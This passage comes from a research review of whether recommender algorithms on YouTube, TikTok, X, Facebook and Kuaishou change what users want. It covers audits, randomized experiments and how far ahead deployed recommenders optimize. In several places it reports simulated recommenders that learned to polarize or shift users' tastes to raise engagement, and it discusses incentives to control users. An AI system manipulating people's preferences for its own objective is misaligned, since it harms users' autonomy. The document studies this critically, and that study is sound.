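| Sock puppet | Tests it for a scripted pattern of behavior | Cannot test it, because the account's tastes are fixed | May record steps of a learned strategy, but not the reason for them |
| Browsing log | Tests it partly, since logs seldom include what people passed over | Gives weak evidence, because old tastes, new tastes and available options all affect viewing | Cannot test it |
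| Counterfactual bot | Tests it by comparing recommendations with the person's own choices | Cannot test it, because the person's history may already reflect earlier influence | Cannot test it |
| Platform records with stated interests | Tests it for the recommendations that the platform logged | Could give evidence if the stated interests were dated | Cannot test it without information about training |

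### Drift toward harmless videos

Audits usually look for increasingly extreme content. The theory, however, predicts a drift toward tastes that are easy to satisfy, which may be bland. Carroll and colleagues attributed differences in engagement partly to platforms having more content for some tastes than for others. TikTok has a huge supply of cooking videos, so a user who comes to prefer them to arguments about vaccines might be easier to keep engaged. An audit that measured extremity would record this change as moderation.

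Pecher and colleagues found that cooking videos displaced videos about vaccines, and they describe the stronger personalization for cooking as positive behavior. It may well be good for users, but we would also expect it from a recommender that had learned to move people toward cooking because cooking fans watch more. Simpler explanations seem more likely. The accounts liked every cooking video, and TikTok may hold back topics prone to misinformation.

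Hosseinmardi and colleagues provide a little evidence against a general drift toward popular videos. They also scored videos by views, likes and comments, and found no consistent difference in popularity between what people watched and what the rule-following bots watched. But that comparison covered only 60 videos per bot, and popular videos are not necessarily the ones that most easily satisfy a particular taste.

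This gap is also a problem for the theory's defenders. If drift toward extreme videos and drift toward cooking both count as support, it is hard to see what audit finding would count against the theory. A fair test would first establish which tastes bring a platform more engagement, then check whether feeds move users toward them.

### Opposing content first

An audit that checks whether recommendations increasingly match a user's views could also miss the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where the recommender showed partisan users opposing articles before returning to articles from their own side. For example, a left-wing user might receive 30 articles in this order: a mix of four left-wing and three centrist articles, then eight right-wing ones, then fifteen left-wing ones. If left-wing articles score −1, centrist ones 0 and right-wing ones 1, the first fifteen average 0.27.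 An auditor who stopped there would conclude that the recommender was showing this user the other side, although the remaining fifteen average −1.

The choice of measure can hide the strategy even in a full-length audit. Haroon and colleagues' test for increasing extremity on YouTube averaged only the videos from each account's own side, so it left out every opposing video. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that changing only the evaluation metric produced "completely different findings."

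Opposing content alone does not show that a recommender is using the strategy. In 2024, Democratic accounts on TikTok received many videos attacking Democrats, while Republican accounts received far fewer attacking Republicans. The simulated recommender, by contrast, treated both sides alike. The TikTok accounts were also automated, so nobody could observe whether the attacks made a person more partisan or more profitable.

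### Users who leave

In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, the recommender's accuracy improved partly because its audience changed. Audits that use single accounts can't detect this, because a sock puppet keeps watching until its script ends, even if a person with the same tastes would have quit on the second day.

Studies of real users often exclude the people who would be most informative here. The Nielsen panel included 48,026 people with at least one recorded YouTube view, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew their histories only from the 4,583 (under 10%) who had watched at least 140 videos. In Park's news app data, the third of users whose clicks least matched their stated interests had a median of two clicks, while the third whose clicks matched best had a median of eight. People may use the app less when it serves them badly, but the measure also tends to show a worse match when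 there are few clicks to compare, so we can't tell from Park's figures whether they do.

Platforms can count the users who leave, although departures also take time to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remaining effect shrinks by a constant percentage each day, about 15% of the total would appear in the first week and 28% within two weeks.

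Users leaving does not by itself support the claim that algorithms influence preferences, but it can hide a change in preferences. If the people whose tastes change most are also the most likely to leave, a study of those who remain will make tastes look more stable than they were.

### Slow changes

An audit that lasts days or weeks cannot reliably detect a shift that takes months. Suppose 30% of people choose a political video over a cooking video when researchers offer them both, and a recommender raises that share by 0.1 percentage points a week. After two weeks the share would be 30.2%, too small a difference to notice. After a year it would be 35.2%, a change for about one person in twenty.

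The number of people needed to detect the shift depends on its size. With one group exposed to the recommender and a comparison group whose share stays at 30%, the number in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares choosing the political video in the two groups. The constant 7.85 reflects two common conventions, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

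| Length of study | Shift in percentage points | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.2 | 826,000 |
| 8 weeks | 0.8 | 52,000 |
| 26 weeks | 2.6 | 5,000 |
| 52 weeks | 5.2 | 1,270 |

Asking each person at the start as well would reduce the number of people needed. If their first answers correlated with their later ones at 0.8, adjusting for them would cut the two-week requirement to about 300,000 people. YouTube could run a study of that size, but it is far beyond what any outside audit could manage.

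Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials*, simulated experiments on a real personalized email newsletter for news, using a model fitted to subscribers' past clicks. They measured effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds that a reader clicks on at least one article in a newsletter under two recommenders. They would need 300 to 400 users in each group to detect a ratio of 1.5, and 750 to 800 to detect a ratio of 1.3. The shift in the example amounts to an odds ratio of about 1.27 after a year, near the smaller of these effects, but only 1.01 after two weeks.

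Recording more videos from the same few accounts is a poor substitute for more users. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) checked the view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour for most of April 2026 to test whether TikTok suppressed one side of several political issues. It found a gap in reach with a p-value below $10^{-140}$ when it treated tens of thousands of hourly observations as independent, but the gap disappeared when it compared accounts instead.

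The same applies to recommendations. If $k$ accounts each receive $m$ videos, and videos in the same feed have a correlation of $r$, the data are worth roughly

$$\frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent observations. For 68 accounts with 1,000 videos each and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 670, not 68,000.

The example also assumes that everyone is equally likely to change. If only one user in ten is susceptible, the average shift is a tenth as large, and a study needs about a hundred times as many people to detect it. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. When Morosini and colleagues changed the age, gender or location on their accounts, they found mostly no effect overall, but significant effects for individual personas were about twice as common as expected by chance.

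Short experiments still have some value. Participants in the workshop agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, in which two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months in 95% of cases. They also list exceptions, many of which concern content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. All of these results concern engagement or other business measures, so they provide little evidence about how fast preferences change. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) reports that there was little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect users' experience,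 or how long its effects last.

A slow weekly shift may also never add up to much. The figure of 5.2 points assumes that each week's change is permanent. If half of what remains of each change fades every four weeks, the total levels off at about 0.6 points, even if the weekly shifts continue. A two-week study can't distinguish these cases.

### What weak drift rules out

Despite these gaps, the audits do test the exposure claim, and this limits how recommendations could change people. In the popular account of radicalization, the feed offers something a little more extreme than what the user already likes, the user comes to like it, and the feed offers something more extreme again. If recommendations barely become more extreme, there is little room for preferences to change this way.

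One might object that sock puppets understate the movement, because a real user's tastes would shift along with the feed and push it further. A rough calculation suggests how large this effect might be. Suppose the slant of a feed moves by $a$ for every unit of change in what a person watches, and the slant of what the person watches moves by $b$ for every unit of change in the feed. An initial change of 1 in the person's viewing then grows to

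$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-ab}$$

as long as $ab$ is less than 1. A sock puppet sets $b$ to zero, so an audit measures only $a$.

In Haroon and colleagues' YouTube audit, the homepages of right accounts were 0.33 further right than those of center accounts, although the right accounts had watched videos with slants of at least 0.6. If the center accounts' viewing averaged zero, $a$, the change in the homepage per unit change in viewing, was at most about 0.55. If $b$ were 0.2, feedback would add only about 12% to the initial change. A runaway loop would need $b$ above 1.8, meaning a person's viewing would have to move almost twice as far as their homepage did. These are averages for one measure on one part of the site, and individuals could differ, but they make a runaway loop in political slant look unlikely for the typical user.

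A feed can change someone's preferences without drifting, though. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a user who sees the same item thirty times goes from slightly liking it to loving it. In Pecher and colleagues' audit, accounts that started with only US politics received about 43 political videos a day. Accounts that watched both sides also saw a gradual drift toward left-leaning videos, but this much political content might affect a person even without that drift. The audit can't show how months of such a feed would affect a person's tastes, because its accounts were automated.

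## Do recommendations change what people want in randomized experiments?

Researchers can test whether recommendations change what people want by randomly assigning people different recommendations and comparing the groups afterward. Random assignment spreads existing tastes, new jobs and reactions to the news roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference at the end probably comes from the recommendations.

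Most such experiments measure political attitudes, such as views on gun control. These are not preferences in the sense used here, because an opinion about gun control is different from a taste for videos about it. Other experiments measure ratings, viewing or the accounts people follow, which are closer to tastes but can change even when tastes don't.

### One session on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran three experiments with 7,851 participants; a later version, published in 2025, reports four experiments with nearly 9,000. Participants first answered a survey. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each participant a starting video, on gun control or the minimum wage, and one of two recommenders.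 After each video, the site offered four more. The "slanted" recommender mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one, while the "balanced" recommender offered equal numbers from both sides. Participants chose up to five videos and then took another survey.

The recommender affected which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but their political attitudes barely changed. The slanted recommender was more one-sided than YouTube's own, so YouTube's toning down of its recommendations in 2019 can't explain why attitudes changed so little.

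Liu, Baum and colleagues caution that their experiments do not cover long-term exposure or especially susceptible people, and that there are practical limits to the effects that academic experiments can detect. A rough calculation shows how this works. If an experiment splits $N$ people equally between two groups, the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting is about

$$\frac{5.6}{\sqrt{N}}$$

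standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another on the outcome. With all 7,851 participants, this comes to 0.06. For a single experiment of average size, it is 0.11. Dividing people further by topic or starting video makes small effects harder to detect, while adjusting for their earlier answers makes it easier.

The experiments therefore count against large, immediate changes in opinion, but they say little about slow ones.

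### Seven weeks on X

A longer experiment did find a change in opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied 4,965 active US users of X in summer 2023. They randomly assigned each participant to one of X's two feeds and paid them to use it for an average of seven weeks. The algorithmic feed ranked posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow. The chronological feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because any user could switch feeds.

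Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test the effect of switching the algorithm on for chronological-feed users separately from the effect of switching it off for algorithmic-feed users.

| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
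|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities in line with Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

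Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. That would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. The switch had no detectable effect on party loyalty or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one.

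Switching the algorithm off did not undo the shift. The index moved 0.02 in the conservative direction, well within the range of chance. This comparison included 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 for switching the algorithm on, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect. The published figures imply a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of 0.12. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. Their sum is about 2.9 standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry.

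A more serious concern is that the two comparisons involve different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people using the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older and better educated on average, and more of them used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one.

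The effect of switching on is also less certain than that of switching off, because fewer people took part in that comparison. Switching on seemed to change the views of Republicans and Independents but hardly those of Democrats, though the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Those who had to switch were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7%, against 20.9% of those who didn't), but checks for bias from dropouts did not change the conclusions.

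The effect may also level off. In the table, people who had switched the algorithm on looked much like those who had used it all along after seven weeks. For example, 40.9% of the first group and 41.0% of the second expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment. If the feed kept shifting opinions at the same rate, the long-standing users' opinions should have shifted further. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign people to be long-standing users.

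The result from X is compatible with the weak effects on the YouTube-like site. If the shift of 0.12 standard deviations built up in equal daily steps over 50 days, each step would be 0.0024 standard deviations. By the formula above, an experiment would need more than five million people to detect a step that small. One viewing session could therefore have as much influence as a day on X without any of the YouTube experiments detecting it.

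### Followed accounts and the asymmetry

Recommendations can have a lasting effect by changing whom people follow. If YouTube recommends the Japanese joiner's channel to the woodworking viewer and he subscribes, he will probably keep seeing its videos even if YouTube stops recommending anything new.

Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this on X. They first compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds, using the first 100 posts in each for participants who had installed a browser extension. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Posts from political activists made up 27.3% of the algorithmic feed and 21.5% of the chronological one. The share of posts from news organizations dropped the most, from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one.

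People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. The effect on following conservative activists was 0.18 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.32). The number of liberal accounts or news outlets they followed did not change significantly.

The researchers then estimated what these people would have seen if they had gone back to the chronological feed. Conservative accounts would have supplied about 24% of the posts, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched. The difference is 9.0 percentage points (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5), an increase of 60%. Switching the algorithm off would have removed the posts it added from accounts people didn't follow, but not those from accounts they had started following because of it.

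Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed had already had time to follow the accounts it showed them. When they switched it off, neither the accounts they followed nor the share of conservative posts in their feeds changed significantly. They saw more from news outlets and less from liberal activists, but their opinions stayed the same.

This may help explain an earlier result from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the 2023 report on this experiment found that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarization or political attitudes. Because the experiment only switched the algorithm off, it can show what happens when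 people stop using an algorithmic feed, but not what would have happened if they had never used one.

The explanation based on followed accounts still needs a direct test. The researchers assigned feeds at random, but participants chose whom to follow. Following new accounts may have changed their opinions, or a change in their opinions may have led them to follow those accounts. The evidence on followed accounts also comes from only 2,387 participants, of whom 556 started on the chronological feed. A stronger test would switch off the algorithm for two groups and, in one of them, also remove the accounts people had followed because of it. If opinions reverted only in that group, followed accounts would be the likely reason that changes in opinion usually persist.

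Opinions may also persist without reinforcement from followed accounts. Someone who has come to distrust Ukraine's president may keep distrusting him without regular reminders. In that case, switching an algorithm off would not reveal its earlier influence.

But the asymmetry cannot explain all of the Meta experiment's null results. Even switching X's algorithm on had no detectable effect on affective polarization. If Meta's platforms worked the same way, an experiment that switched their algorithms on might also have found no change in polarization, even if more specific opinions changed.

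Experiments in which people leave a platform offer indirect evidence that followed accounts play a role, because leaving also cuts them off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook also removes friends' posts and frees up time, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

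People may follow a new account because they have new information rather than a new preference, so the change in their opinions is better evidence that the feed changed them.

### More news on YouTube

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024), Yu, Haroon and colleagues tested whether people watch more news when YouTube offers them more of it. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for four weeks, and analyzed the 1,188 who used the site enough during the study. After a week of observation, they used the extension for two weeks to try to increase news viewing in two ways. For one randomly chosen group, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes, so that YouTube would treat these people as interested in news. For another group, it displayed banners about the benefits of news.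 A third group received neither.

| Group with hidden news videos | News as a share of recommendations | News as a share of videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, before | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Weeks 2 and 3, during | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Week 4, after | 19.0% | 8.7% |

While the hidden videos were playing, this group watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. In the following week, the difference was 0.25 videos, which was still statistically significant. The banners had no detectable effect, and only 12.7% of the people who saw them clicked the button for news.

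In the final week, news still made up about twice as large a share of what people watched as before the experiment. But YouTube was also still recommending more than twice as much news, so this does not show that people had become more interested in it. A rough check is to divide the share of news watched by the share recommended. This ratio should have risen if people had become more interested in news, but it fell from 0.57 in the first week to 0.46 in the last. However, the last week fell around Christmas or New Year for most participants, which may have reduced their interest in news.

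The viewing data can also be used to estimate the feedback loop between users and recommendations. When the share of news in a person's recommendations rose by one percentage point, the share of news in their viewing rose by 0.16 points the next day. A one-point rise in the viewing share raised the recommendation share by only 0.02 points the next day. Multiplying the two gives 0.0032, so one trip around the loop adds about a third of one percent to the original change. This is far below what a runaway loop would require, although the estimates do not come from random assignment and effects that last several days would add more.

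Yu and colleagues also report that watching more news had no effect on political participation, polarization, support for democratic norms or beliefs about true and false claims. This evidence is weaker than the viewing results because the researchers related each person's attitudes to the amount of news that person watched, controlling for the assigned group. The estimate therefore depends on differences between people in the same group, who chose how much news to watch. The researchers also point out that two weeks may have been too short for attitudes to change.

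### Ratings and tastes

The three laboratory experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) come closer to measuring taste. In the first two, participants saw a recommender's rating for a television program, watched the program and then rated it themselves. Their ratings moved toward the one they had seen, a bias known as anchoring. The third experiment examined how the effect varied within individual participants. Overall, people tended to give higher ratings when they had seen higher ones, and the effect depended partly on how reliable they thought the recommender was.

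Participants in the television experiments rated each program immediately after watching it, so faulty memory is an unlikely explanation. But the recommendations may have changed only the ratings they reported, not how much they enjoyed the program. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later set of laboratory experiments by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, supports part of the second explanation. Graphical displays produced less bias than numerical ones, although no display removed it completely. One reason for the bias was that the recommendation and the person's answer used compatible scales. A person who has just seen "4.5 stars" may find it easy to answer with a similar number of stars, whatever they felt about the program.

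ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors* summarizes follow-up research in which recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay for items, as well as how they rated them. This is better evidence about preferences, since paying for something means choosing it over other uses of the money, but it doesn't show that the change lasts. These experiments also concern how a displayed rating affects the value people place on the item it describes, while the claim about YouTube and TikTok is that watching a series of recommended videos changes which videos people want next.

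Research on interests outside the laboratory often lacks random assignment. Liu and Cong (2023) studied Zhihu, China's largest platform for sharing knowledge, where recommendations can draw on a user's social network. They set out to learn how the effects of such recommendations differ from users' "inherent tendencies" (HKUST, 2024). *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* lists their study among those arguing that recommenders narrow people's interests. In an interview for McDonough School of Business' *The Edge*, Cong describes the study as a large quasi-experiment, meaning it compares groups that the researchers did not assign at random. Its conclusions therefore depend on how similar the groups would have been without the recommendations.

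#### A campaign against late nights

The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* did use random assignment. In spring 2022, a Chinese short-video platform tried to encourage users to sleep by raising the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers it was time for bed. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for one week, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. The analysis covered 100,000 users from each group. A reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group.

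The campaign backfired. During that week, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The reported standard error for the late-night effect in the first week is about 0.4 percentage points, but it was calculated as if each person's eight days of use were independent observations. Even if those days were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be only about 1.2 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

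The researchers attribute the lasting effect mainly to the recommender. They think it had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content until those users' responses to the reminders corrected this. If so, users' feeds changed while their preferences stayed the same.

To test this, they divided the viewing of each category into two parts:

$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of those that users played}.$$

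The recommender gave more space to categories popular with fans of celebrity content, such as games and anime. But users also played a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category. This could mean the recommender was choosing better videos within each category, or that users had become more eager to watch. The researchers favor the first explanation. They would expect the increase to be concentrated in celebrity-related categories if the reminders had worked like advertisements, but it was not. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, also did not change.

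But the changes in the feed were small. During the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by 1.46% from a base of 2.03%, or about 0.03 percentage points. Games gained about 0.15 points. These changes seem unlikely to explain a 15% increase in late-night use, so better choices of videos within categories would have to account for most of it. Some users may also have formed a habit of staying up with the app. The researchers argue against this because the mix of categories changed, whereas a habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns. But someone can habitually open the app at 2 a.m. without always watching the same kinds of videos. The experiment provides strong evidence that a small change in recommendations can affect behavior for weeks, but it doesn't show how much of that effect came from changes in what people wanted.

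### How easily do preferences move?

What people watch seems to change quickly when recommendations change. Participants in the news experiment watched a much larger share of news within two weeks, and much of the increase disappeared the week after the hidden videos stopped. Opinions on specific issues change less and more slowly. On X, anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by 7.4 percentage points in seven weeks (confidence interval 1.8 to 13.0). That is about one point a week, ten times the rate in the earlier example of a slow change that audits would miss. But it was one of the larger effects in the experiment, so most opinions probably changed less. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change detectably in the same period.

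The evidence that recommendations change people's tastes is weaker. None of these experiments offered people the same set of videos before and after a long period of different recommendations. The laboratory studies show that recommendations can affect ratings and willingness to pay in the short term. The field experiments show lasting changes in behavior, but these have other possible explanations. The experiments therefore support the influence claim well for some political opinions on one platform in 2023, where the effect was modest, but only partly for tastes in videos.

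The asymmetry on X matters for the theory because a recommender gains more from changing people if the change lasts. The change seems to last when users keep the accounts they followed or the opinions they formed.

### Why influence does not establish learning

In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on changed people's opinions and raised an overall measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Both effects fit what Russell describes, but a myopic recommender, which ranks posts by how people are likely to respond right away, could also produce them. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, as one would expect from such a system. If posts by conservative activists got strong responses in 2023, the system would show more of them, and some users would become more conservative as a side effect.

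X's algorithm learned to influence users only if its training favored certain posts because of their effect on users. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions and engagement, but did not test whether people used X more because their opinions had changed. They also note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Someone at the company could have decided to favor certain content, and the experiment would have found the same change in opinions even if the algorithm had learned nothing about its effect on users.

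The sleep campaign is also weak evidence that the recommender is not good at finding such opportunities. If the researchers' explanation is right, the recommender was missing engagement from tastes its users already had until employees changed the ranking for a week. It therefore seems less likely to have learned to create new tastes, which is harder, though it might still have done so where the effect was large.

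An experiment on the learning claim would have to vary how recommenders are trained. A platform could train one recommender on immediate responses and another on responses over several months, then randomly assign users to them. Researchers would then check whether the second recommender got less engagement at first but later recovered it by changing what its users chose from a fixed set of videos. The X experiment compared a finished algorithm with a chronological feed, so it could not distinguish effects on users that the algorithm had learned to produce from accidental ones.

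## How far ahead do deployed recommenders optimize?

The standard recommender ranks items by a weighted combination of predicted responses, and it optimizes only for the user's immediate response. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which reports an experiment on YouTube, describes the site's ranking model at the time as myopic in this way. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) reports that Facebook used a similar formula to decide which notifications to send.

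Companies still typically train the models that pick candidate items on short-sighted goals, such as predicting the next item a user will choose, according to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026).

Using a longer user history doesn't make a recommender optimize further ahead. *KuaFu* (2026) describes user profiles that cover two years of behavior, twice as long as the profiles they replaced. The extra history helps the recommender predict what a person will do next, but it doesn't add the person's later behavior to what the recommender optimizes. Ranking by watch time doesn't lengthen the horizon either, if the score counts only the time spent on the recommended video.

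Some companies have gone further by using reinforcement learning, which can train a system to maximize reward over a whole sequence of choices.

### Two experiments on YouTube

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that YouTube had in production. It used REINFORCE, an algorithm that learns to favor choices that were followed by more reward. The reward for recommending a video included the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. The researchers also discounted later activity, by a factor they don't give.

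This model was one of many that proposed candidate videos, and a separate ranking model chose which of them people saw. If the ranking model optimized only for the short term, it could discard a video whose benefits would mostly come later.

In live tests, one improvement to the model, which corrected for YouTube recommending many videos at once, raised the time people spent watching videos by 0.85%. Another, which added data from more varied recommendations, raised watch time by 0.07%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that such gains cannot be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test. The gains also do not measure the value of a longer horizon, since both versions in every test had the same reward.

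The experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* tested a longer horizon by replacing the YouTube ranking model's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. The method, SlateQ, trains the model on pairs of consecutive visits to the homepage. The value of a clicked video is the engagement it gets now plus the predicted value of what YouTube will show at the next visit. That prediction includes the value of the visit after it, so the model can learn about engagement many visits ahead without training on long sequences of visits.

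Because people return at irregular intervals, SlateQ discounts by time. A reward at time $t_2$ has the weight

$$\gamma^{(t_2 - t_1)/c}$$

relative to one at time $t_1$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $c$ sets the time scale. The researchers also capped each user's record at $N$ days. They do not give $N$, $\gamma$ or $c$, and the choice matters a great deal. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a reward one week away keeps 70% of its weight if $c$ is a day, but only about 0.02% if $c$ is an hour.

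The test ran for three weeks on a small fraction of users. Their sessions had significantly more engagement time than the control group's, although the paper shows the size of the gain only in a graph. The two ranking models had the same structure and inputs, so the gain probably came from the longer horizon, which captured engagement that YouTube's myopic ranker missed.

That extra engagement may not have come from changed tastes, since a ranker that optimizes for the long term can also raise engagement by, for example, starting a viewer on a series. The paper describes a test rather than a full launch.

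### Notifications at Facebook

Gauci and colleagues report that Facebook replaced its older formula with reinforcement learning for certain types of notification. The system estimates the long-term value of sending each possible notification and of dropping it, and sends it if the value of sending is higher by a large enough margin. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. Activity and meaningful interactions rose significantly, but the researchers don't report the size of the increase or the discount factor.

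A related system decides when to notify people who manage Facebook pages. Its training data covered several weeks, so it could learn which managers would stay active if Facebook kept notifying them. It improved daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity.

Facebook's engineers also built a tool to check whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. The tool looks for a feature of the user's situation that the system's actions affect and that predicts reward. If it finds none, a one-step method is enough. Everitt and colleagues use nearly the same chain, from action through user to reward, to identify an incentive to control something. A problem thus suits long-horizon training when the system can gain by changing its users' situation, although the feature it changes might be as harmless as how many notifications they have recently received.

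These systems optimized far enough ahead to shape habits. But they only decided whether to send a notification, so they had few ways to change what kinds of videos someone likes.

### Return visits at Kuaishou

The best-documented long horizon belongs to Kuaishou. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a system called RLUR to shorten the time until users next open the app. It minimizes

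$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T_i,$$

where $T_i$ is the gap between session $i$ and the next one. The discount factor is 0.95 per session, which gives a horizon of roughly 20 sessions. That is five days for someone who opens the app four times a day, and almost three weeks for someone who opens it once. Within a session, the researchers did not discount at all, because otherwise the weight of the user's return would have shrunk with every request for more videos. The full system also rewards watch time and interactions.

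RLUR went into full production. Compared with a standard method for tuning the ranking, it increased app opens by 0.450% and daily users by 0.2%. One-day retention rose by 0.053% and seven-day retention by 0.063%. These gains are small, but Cai and colleagues consider a 0.01% improvement in retention statistically significant on such a platform.

The live comparison changed the whole training method, so it can't show how much the horizon contributed. A simulation in the same paper tested the horizon separately. With a basic version that counted only the next return, users came back after an average of 2.001 days. A discount factor of 0.9 per session lowered the average to 1.961 days, a reduction of 2%. Adding techniques for handling noise and delay lowered it to 1.892 days, a larger reduction than looking further ahead had produced.

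RLUR also has limited control over what it recommends. Other models first predict eight responses to each video, such as watch time, likes and follows. RLUR sets the weight of each prediction for each user at each moment, and the user sees the six videos with the highest total scores. It can't directly select more videos about politics, for example, and could favor a video that would change the user's tastes only if some choice of weights raised that video's score. The simulated recommenders that learned to polarize their users selected content directly, which made that strategy much easier to find.

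### Stand-ins for the long term

Some recent uses of reinforcement learning do not have a long horizon. Kuaishou has deployed OneRec, which generates recommendations with one large model instead of the usual sequence of steps, on feeds with 400 million daily users. According to Matveev and colleagues, its reinforcement learning trains the model to agree with a ranking model's scores, not to optimize long-term reward. If those scores predict immediate responses, OneRec optimizes no further ahead than the ranking model does.

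Matveev and colleagues trained their own system to look ahead within a music-listening session. They used a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten tracks. They tested the system only on recorded data.

Other companies use a short-term signal in place of a long-term outcome. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest that prioritizes items people are likely to save and revisit. The paper reports no known use of reinforcement learning at Pinterest's scale that explicitly targeted long-term revisits, and it calls optimizing for events several days away highly challenging. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* similarly avoids REINFORCE-style methods, because they are often hard to train and to deploy across different parts of a platform. It describes Netflix's approach as a specific stand-in reward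 in a bandit setting, where the system treats each recommendation as a separate choice.

A short-term stand-in for a long-term goal lets a myopic system serve that goal, but gives it little incentive to sacrifice engagement now. Suppose people who save woodworking videos tend to return, so the platform rewards the recommender for saves. The recommender will show the viewer whatever he is likely to save today. It gets no reward for showing him a video he won't save, even if that video would change what he saves next month. Like any myopic recommender, it could still change his tastes as a side effect.

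Kuaishou continues to work on longer-term value. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) targets the lasting value of the relationship between a user and an author. A system could further that goal by getting people to follow new accounts, which may be how X's algorithm had a lasting effect on opinions.

### Why a long horizon may achieve little

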